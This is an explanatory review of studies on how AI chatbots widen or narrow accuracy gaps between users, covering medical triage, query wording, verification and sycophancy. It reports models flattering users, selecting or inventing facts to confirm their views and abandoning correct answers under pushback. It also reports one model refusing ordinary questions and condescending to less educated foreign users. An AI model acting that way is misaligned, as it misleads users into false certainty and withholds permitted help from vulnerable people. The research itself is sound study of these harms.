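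To test whether a query's wording matters, the researchers showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". They assigned the queries at random, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. On nuclear energy, crime and petrol prices, the groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

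The effect on disagreement was smaller in a study that followed 751 people through the whole process. They gave their view of caffeine, searched Google with either their own term or a balanced one they were given, and then gave their view again. People who began one point apart ended about 0.64 points apart after using their own terms and 0.55 points apart after using the balanced one. Some of the convergence in both groups may be regression to the mean, but that can't explain the difference between them. Searches shaped by people's beliefs therefore seem to slow convergence slightly rather than drive people apart.

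These studies measured beliefs rather than accuracy, and caffeine has both risks and benefits. The problem could be worse when one side is false and the user's wording leads to it. In the extreme case, the user has already chosen the source. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found that searches for a particular unreliable site were a small share of all searches but accounted for more than 82% of engagement with such sites.

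Leung and Urminsky also tested several remedies. A second search didn't help. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their mind roughly halved the effect of the wording. Changing the assistant took less effort from users. When 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability, those who got deliberately balanced answers had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards than those who got narrowly relevant ones, and they found the answers just as useful. This shows broader answers can shift the average belief, but not that they make it more accurate. Leung and Urminsky warn that on topics with a lot of misinformation, broader results could expose some users to more of it.

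### Questions that leave out what matters

A neutral question can also get a poor answer if it omits something important. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to assess as if they were the patient. The ten scenarios had causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

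The researchers randomly gave participants one of three chatbots or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The group without an assigned chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

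The conversations broke down in two places. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. At least another 34 occurred because the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final answer.

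The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether their symptoms could be due to stress. Even when two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

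Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the list at random. Because the scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions, participants would have scored about 69% by copying down everything the chatbot suggested.

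This experiment compared people with models and didn't measure the gap between strong and weak users. But a user with some medical knowledge is more likely to know which symptoms to mention and to recognise the right suggestion, so both failures probably hurt uninformed users most. In the Argentine office experiment, the researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so nobody had to work out what to tell it. That may be one reason the gap narrowed so much there.

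*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and what a model needs. Doctors close this gap by asking about the patient's history, which is often most of the work of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

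Patients can also include misleading details in their questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the service was much more likely to change its recommendation in borderline cases when told that friends or family had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide interval of 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A patient whose relatives are wrongly relaxed about chest pain could therefore get worse advice by mentioning their view than by reporting only the pain.

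### Who the user appears to be

An assistant may answer the same question differently depending on what it has been told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this at MIT with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Before each multiple-choice question, they inserted either a short biography of an invented user or nothing. One of these users, Alexei, came from a small Russian village, had little schooling, wrote broken English and liked fishing.

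In one version of the test, the researchers kept the hobbies and other details the same and changed only education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
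| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Results varied widely among the three models. Claude's science score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by only 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4 showed no significant differences with these biographies, although with another set it scored 2 to 3 points lower on science for less educated users. Llama's science score fell by 21 points even for the more educated American, so any biography seems to have lowered it, and the drop is weak evidence of bias against people with less schooling. On the misconceptions, Llama did slightly better with a biography than without one.

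Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which count as incorrect answers. Across the main tests, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question was unrelated to the fishing and old cars in his biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

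Suppose the 80% and 60% users got advice as unequal as Claude's science answers to the two Iranian users, which were right 94.8% and 69.3% of the time. Under the simple advice formula, the gap would stay at about 20 points instead of falling to about 13. Even the largest difference in the table would only cancel the narrowing, as long as people relied mostly on their own judgement. If they copied the answers, the less educated user would end up about 25 points behind, regardless of either user's own ability.

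Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. Companies train models on human ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The researchers don't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Alexei does, though assistants that remember earlier conversations can collect similar information.

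The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varied the English of the request itself instead of adding a biography. The study used a language model to translate real Chinese writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models that anyone can download. Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale for each step up a four-level scale on features such as spelling or how well the request developed its ideas. By comparison, replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

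The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised replies. This may be partly because vague, undeveloped requests, like incomplete questions, give the model less to work with. Zhou and colleagues used another model to judge the replies and scored only the first one, so users might recover some of the lost quality by asking again.

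Tests that reveal a user's identity in only one way can mislead. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found only small differences between the replies to different age groups, and some of them changed direction depending on whether the user stated their age or the chat history implied it. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that simulated users who learned from a personalised model were 10.5% less accurate on average than those who learned from a standard one. This result may not apply to real users, since simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones in Bean and colleagues' experiment. None of these studies repeats the biography test on the leading closed models of 2026, so they don't show whether any of those models has a drop as large as Claude 3 Opus's.

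### Who checks the answer

People who receive the same wrong answer may differ in whether they check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered three of the questions correctly and three incorrectly. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

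Most participants were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question and 63 never visited any. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check.

The table shows how the odds of a correct final answer differed for people one standard deviation higher on each trait, with the other measured factors held constant.

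| Trait | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 72% higher | 31% lower |
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | 42% higher | 36% lower |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | No clear difference | 51% higher |

Trusting the chatbot helped users when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over all six questions. Users who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the wrong answer, which is more surprising because people who know a topic should be better at spotting mistakes. Perhaps they knew just enough for a plausible answer to sound right. Users rated their own familiarity and were not tested on it, so the result may not apply to real experts.

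Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but it didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people checked. These findings are compatible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

More checking might not have closed the gap. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict or mislead, so checking may work better on everyday questions. They also didn't assign anyone to check, so those who checked may have differed from those who didn't in other ways.

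### What better models would change

More capable models could compensate for incomplete questions by asking for the missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople value this in a health assistant, even when it delays the answer by several turns. But more medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will ask. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they often failed to ask for needed clarification and recommended non-urgent care too early. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort patient safety reports, the ability to notice missing information fell much faster than accuracy in smaller and freely downloadable models. People who rely on cheaper models may therefore have to supply more of the right details themselves.

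Small changes in wording also matter. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models change their recommendations when a patient's text differs in medically irrelevant ways. The size of the problem is harder to establish. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with both exam-style prompts and natural patient messages, and found that the format affects how often they appear to fail.

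Real conversations show little sign of steady improvement in newer models. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed people's health chats in four Global South countries. In all four, the share of high-risk replies rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 reversed the rise only in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to newer models, so this doesn't prove that the models got worse. The smaller "mini" versions were riskier than the full ones.

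Better models should offer fewer wrong diagnoses, which would make it easier for patients to pick out the right one. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that users will automatically benefit. An answer also has to be clear enough for someone with no medical knowledge to act on.

Whether an AI assistant corrects for one-sided questions depends more on its design than on its ability. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's early AI version of Bing sometimes rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as a search for pros and cons, but the wording of a question about caffeine still affected people's beliefs.

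Making a model more knowledgeable wouldn't necessarily help users whose background changes the answer, either. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer some questions for less educated foreigners but answered the same questions correctly for other people, so it already had the knowledge. The differences were much smaller for GPT-4, which suggests that a company can largely avoid this inequality, but it has to test for it, ideally with real users rather than invented biographies.

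Users who don't check a chatbot's answers would gain the most from greater accuracy, because they would accept fewer mistakes. Trusting and sceptical users did about equally well with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. With one that is nearly always right, trusting users should do better on average, because sceptics would reject good answers. Trusting users would still be the most exposed to any remaining errors.

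## Whether agreeable assistants strengthen what users already believe

An assistant's answer can also depend on the opinion the user expresses. A chatbot may be more sympathetic to skipping a flu jab if the user says they are leaning that way than if they say the opposite. Many researchers worry that this kind of sycophancy entrenches whatever people already believe. Their argument has four steps:

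1. Assistants lean towards the view that the user has expressed.
2. Users treat the assistant's reply as independent evidence.
3. People who get independent evidence for a view become surer of it.
4. So users become surer of the view they started with, whether it is true or false.

Agreeable assistants could make misinformed users harder to correct even if no one changes their answer and the accuracy gap stays the same, as in the echo calculation.

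### How far assistants lean towards the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

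Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies on messages from users who were leaning one way on a decision. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no clear increase in this tendency since 2024.

Agreeableness matters most when the user is wrong, because the assistant may give up a correct answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-5.4-mini questions about common misconceptions, then having a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. The model ended on the right answer 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when instructed to put agreement first. The instructions barely changed its score on ordinary exam questions, so the model had the same knowledge in each case.

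The UK AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain. They agreed most with users who wrote that they were convinced of something, less with those who wrote that they believed it, and least with those who simply stated it. GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agreeable assistants could hurt misinformed users most. In the welfare survey by Kuklinski and colleagues, the people furthest from the truth were generally the most certain, so they may also be the most likely to get agreement from a chatbot. If chatbots agree with misinformed users more than with informed ones, the accuracy gap between the two groups can widen.

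### Whether users notice

Users don't seem very good at recognising sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people who discussed politics with chatbots thought the ones that validated their views were unbiased and the ones that challenged their views were highly biased. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called an agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

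Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from AI, but its agreement influenced them about as much. Knowing that AI can be sycophantic may not help much either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot had about the same effect on people who considered sycophancy a major downside of AI as on everyone else.

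### How selected evidence can mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a rational user can become overconfident. The user they model follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The user's only mistake is to assume that the assistant's evidence is a fair sample when the assistant has chosen it to fit what the user said.

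Suppose a new restaurant is good, and 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that it is. Good restaurants get 80% favourable reviews and bad ones get 20%. Each person tells an assistant what they think of the restaurant and asks to see a review. In the model, people are as likely to state a view as they think it is to be true, so 60 say the restaurant is good and 40 say it is bad.

An unbiased assistant picks a review at random for each person. Eighty people see a favourable one, which raises their belief that the restaurant is good from 60% to 86%, and 20 see an unfavourable one, which lowers it to 27%. The average belief rises to 74%, and more reviews would bring it close to 100%.

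A sycophantic assistant instead picks a review typical of the kind of restaurant the user described. Of the 60 people who said the restaurant was good, 48 see a favourable review, as do eight of the 40 who said it was bad. Confidence that the restaurant is good rises to 86% among these 56 people and falls to 27% among the other 44, so the average stays at exactly 60%.

The same result holds for any set of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h before the reply, and p(d | h) the chance of seeing evidence d if h is true. The average belief in h after the reply is

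Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_k p(d | k) p(k)] × Σ_k p(d | k) p(k)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. The final sum is the probability that the assistant produces evidence d when users voice each hypothesis k with probability p(k) and the assistant draws its evidence from k. It equals the denominator in the brackets, so the two cancel. That leaves p(h) times the sum of p(d | h) over all possible evidence. That sum is 1, so the average belief is still p(h).

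Individual users still become more certain. If the 40 people who called the restaurant bad keep saying so, about four in five of the reviews they see will be unfavourable. After ten reviews, most of them will be over 99% sure that it is bad, while most of the other 60 will be just as sure that it is good. The same 60 people are still right, but a group that was mildly optimistic is now sharply divided.

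The average stays the same only because people voice their views in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 voiced the likelier view, they would all say the restaurant was good, and the sycophantic assistant would raise the average belief to 74%, just as the unbiased one did. If they had all started out 60% sure it was bad, the same assistant would lower the average belief in the truth from 40% to 26%. Sycophancy therefore pushes people further in the direction they already lean, which widens the gap in belief between those who lean towards the truth and those who lean away from it.

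### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another example. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

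| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess, and both groups became more confident. People who saw random examples gave five times as many correct answers as those who used the default chatbot. About 70% of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, which suggests that many knew they hadn't found the answer. In this report's terms, random examples made some misinformed users informed and many others uninformed.

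Random examples may have worked better than contradictory ones because they ruled out more wrong guesses at once. An example such as 2-8-14 shows that the numbers needn't go up by two, but it still fits the wrong idea that they must go up.

A fifth version of the chatbot flattered participants but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The default chatbot's users did no better, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery.

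These results depend heavily on the choice of rule. The numbers 2-4-6 suggest something narrower than the true rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. Every example that fits this guess also fits the true rule, so confirming examples can't reveal the mistake. If the narrower rule had been the correct one, many participants would have guessed it immediately, and confirming examples would have rightly made them more confident.

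The experiment therefore mainly tests people who start out wrong, when confirming examples teach them very little. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that looking for confirming examples is often sensible and misleads people mainly when their guess is narrower than the truth. Some everyday beliefs have this form. Someone who thinks that only expensive running shoes prevent injuries could read about any number of uninjured runners in expensive shoes without learning whether cheap ones work as well.

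The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it compares ways of choosing examples rather than AI with no AI. More people dropped out of the random-example group than out of the others, with 16% giving no final confidence rating. Even if all of those people had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

### Long conversations and selected truths

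In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations to explain why some people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after extended chatbot use. They cite a count of almost 300 such cases.

The simulated user starts out undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the two views, with a probability proportional to how likely they think it is. The assistant looks at two relevant facts before replying. In this example, vaccines are safe, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety. If vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 40%. An impartial assistant mentions one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic one chooses or invents the fact that best supports what the user just said.

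Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. With an impartial assistant, this almost never happened. With an assistant that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts, it happened in half the conversations. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial assistant.

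Preventing the assistant from inventing facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and only 40% of all the facts point that way. An assistant that always looks for supporting facts will still show the user one 64% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the two facts points towards danger (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If vaccines really were dangerous, an impartial assistant would show such facts 60% of the time. A user who thinks the assistant is impartial will therefore conclude that vaccines are dangerous, even though everything the assistant has told them is true.

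The truth still has an advantage, because the assistant can find a supporting fact 84% of the time when the user says that vaccines are safe. Across both cases, most of its replies point towards the truth if the user thinks there is at least a 29% chance that vaccines are safe. Below that, most point towards the false view, and the user tends to become more misinformed. An assistant that always selects facts this way would usually help informed and undecided users, but harm those who are firmly wrong.

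A user who knew exactly how the assistant worked could correct for its sycophancy. If they said that vaccines were dangerous and got a reassuring fact, they could infer that both facts the assistant had to choose from were reassuring. In simulations, wary users knew that the assistant might be sycophantic but had to work out how often. They became sure of the false view much less often, though still more often than with an impartial assistant. Truthful but selective replies misled them more than partly invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

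These simulations show that a user can reason well and still end up confidently wrong, but they don't show how often this happens to real people. The simulated user has no other source of information, while a real one can ask a doctor or read a newspaper.

### Experiments on political views

Several experiments have measured how agreeable chatbots affect people's opinions, but their comparison groups differ. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version of the chatbot, another with a version that validated their views, and a third with one that challenged them. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. This group got no advice about gun control, so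 it serves much the same purpose as a group that didn't use AI.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot instructed to validate users made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made them 4.04 points more certain. A chatbot that challenged users made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

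The third experiment tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Chatbots agreed or disagreed with participants, either with supporting facts or without any. Agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. This fits both theoretical models, in which the assistant misleads people through the evidence it selects.

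Naveed and Fain found less difference between chatbots. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% of those with the version that had no special instructions.

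This study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the ordinary version strengthened users' existing opinions. It suggests that an assistant with more independent judgement makes people doubt themselves a little more often. Participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying, which gives companies a reason not to offer it.

None of these political questions has an agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show whether informed and misinformed people respond differently.

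### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom Reddit readers had judged to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot.

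In the live conversations, people who used the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined quarrels, the difference in how right people felt was one and a half to two points.

But the experiments only compared supportive replies with critical ones. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support, so it is unclear how much the supportive chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the critical one lowered it. An ordinary conversation might have changed their confidence very little.

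In the imagined quarrels, the supportive chatbot moved people away from the readers' verdict, which is the closest thing to a right answer. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was at fault, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise after talking to the critical chatbot may have had little to apologise for.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest comparison between people who used AI and people who didn't. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included splitting savings between a bank account and shares, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to give a stranger. After saying which way they leaned, they either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot first, or talked first to one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning. The conversations lasted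 about three minutes. The suggested opening message mentioned the person's leaning, and participants edited the message only 14% of the time.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. A given consideration was 29 percentage points more likely to come up when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it.

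But people's choices moved closer together. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, that gap was 0.22 smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would also have affected the people who had no chat.

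The researchers surveyed 249 academics in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart. The experiment found that choices converged, and only 10% of the academics had predicted convergence at least that large.

The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of these were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. The only marginally significant effect in the other direction was in a task about how much people would pay for coffee. Convergence did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

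The figure of 0.22 may exaggerate the effect, however, because three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everybody who leans towards an option already chooses it, almost any change of mind will bring the groups closer together, even if the chatbot has merely confused people. When the researchers used certainty instead of choices in these three tasks, the overall convergence fell to 0.14, which was still statistically significant.

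In the seven tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations and made people about 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their answers. The drop in error makes confusion an unlikely explanation for the convergence as a whole.

The chatbot with the extra instruction was more sycophantic than any of the 54 other models the researchers tested. On average, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It largely eliminated the convergence in people's choices, so sycophancy does seem to work against convergence, but it didn't push those choices further apart than they were without a chatbot.

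Two conversations about a shared fund show how an agreeable chatbot might strengthen what a user already believes. Three people each have $3 and secretly decide how much to contribute, and the fund grows by 20% before they split it equally. One participant, who was leaning towards contributing little, talked to the ordinary chatbot. It pointed out that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to them, but that everyone would end up with $3.60 if they all contributed everything. The participant then gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot encouraged them to trust their instincts. These are only two people, but their conversations show how a chatbot can be sympathetic and still tell someone something they hadn't considered.

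### Why the findings differ

The experiments become easier to reconcile once we look at what each one compared.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Default chatbot with random examples | Fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validating chatbot with a chat about pets | Views became more extreme and more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot with a chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
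| Cheng and colleagues | Supportive replies with critical ones | People felt more in the right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot with no chat | Choices converged and accuracy improved |

One important difference is how much new information the assistant provides. Someone leaning towards a choice has probably already thought of several reasons for it, so one reason against it may matter more than another in favour. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured people's leanings, but 38% of the considerations it raised went against them. In the number puzzle, examples chosen to fit a narrow guess gave people almost no information that could change their minds.

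The results from the two chatbots allow a rough estimate of how one-sided an assistant has to be before it makes people's choices diverge. Choices converged by 0.22 standard deviations when 62% of the considerations were supportive, and by 0.03 when 77% were. If the relationship is linear, choices would start to diverge at about 80%, or four supporting considerations for every opposing one. This threshold could be quite different for other topics, particularly ones tied to people's identity, which Conlon and Schwardmann mention as a possible exception.

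The more sycophantic chatbot polarised people's confidence that the right choice lay on the side they had been leaning towards, by 0.12 standard deviations, but it didn't push their choices apart. The ordinary chatbot didn't polarise confidence. So the amplification argument is partly right about confidence, at least for an assistant more sycophantic than those on the market, but less accurate about what people will do.

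Users seem to dislike criticism without wanting more flattery than they already get. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted supportive replies more than critical ones and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between their ordinary and sycophantic versions. Companies may therefore have little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic.

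### What is missing on informed and misinformed users

Choices can converge without the accuracy gap narrowing, as in the hypothetical probability puzzle. Who benefits depends on the right answer. Suppose a chatbot moves one group's estimate from 80 to 75 and another's from 40 to 45. If the right answer is 60, both groups become more accurate, but if it is 80, the first group, which was right, becomes less accurate.

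Conlon and Schwardmann report accuracy for all participants combined, without separating those who initially leaned toward the right answer from those who leaned toward a wrong one. Because average accuracy rose while choices converged, people who started out wrong probably gained more, but this is an inference. The researchers could test it with their existing data, since they know both the initial leaning and the right answer in the objective tasks.

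The closest comparison is based on whether people understood the task. Choices converged by 0.36 standard deviations among people who made at least one mistake on the initial comprehension questions, compared with 0.19 among those who made none. This would fit the idea that less informed people learn more from a chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and it concerns convergence rather than accuracy.

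The effects over longer periods are also unclear. The conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, whereas the simulated ones that ended in false certainty could run to 100 rounds. A chatbot that makes users' choices more similar in a three-minute chat about savings might have a different effect on someone who returns every evening to discuss the same suspicion about their neighbours.

Some evidence from regular users is reassuring. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices converged more among people who used AI at least once a week than among those who used it less. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI regularly, and people who find it informative may use it more. None of these experiments followed the same people through months of conversations, so they can't rule out a slow drift towards false certainty.

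## What users can do once the assistant is taken away

Most of the experiments described so far tested people while they had an assistant, or just after it had answered the question they were tested on. Few show what the same people could do alone with a new question.

If people build a skill by practising it, a gap that closes while they have an assistant can reopen once the assistant is gone. Suppose two students prepare for an exam with 100 practice problems. Working alone, the stronger student can solve 80% of them and the weaker one 50%, and each gains a percentage point for every ten problems they work through. Without an assistant, both would work through all 100 and score 90% and 60% in the exam. With an assistant, they solve the problems they can and copy the other answers. Both hand in perfect homework, so the gap between their homework scores is zero. But the stronger student has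 worked through 80 problems and the weaker one only 50, so they score 88% and 55% in the exam, a gap of 33 points instead of 30.

The weaker student can't solve as many problems, so they gain more from the help but also miss more practice. The result reverses if the help teaches them enough. If both students read an explanation of each problem they can't solve, and learn twice as much from it as from solving a problem themselves, they score 92% and 65%, and the gap shrinks to 27 points. So we need to know whether people learn more from the help than they would have by doing the work.

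In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes the tool people get, which researchers can assign at random, from how people use it, which people usually choose for themselves. If people who ask for hints later do better than people who ask for answers, the hints may have helped, or more motivated people may have asked for hints.

### Spotting fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged four new items alone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to talk people out of wrong answers and removed the items it misjudged in testing.

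Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points with the chatbot. People whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations, and people whose first answer was right kept it in 99%. For a typical item, the accuracy gap between informed and misinformed participants therefore fell from 100 points to about 18.

Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones.

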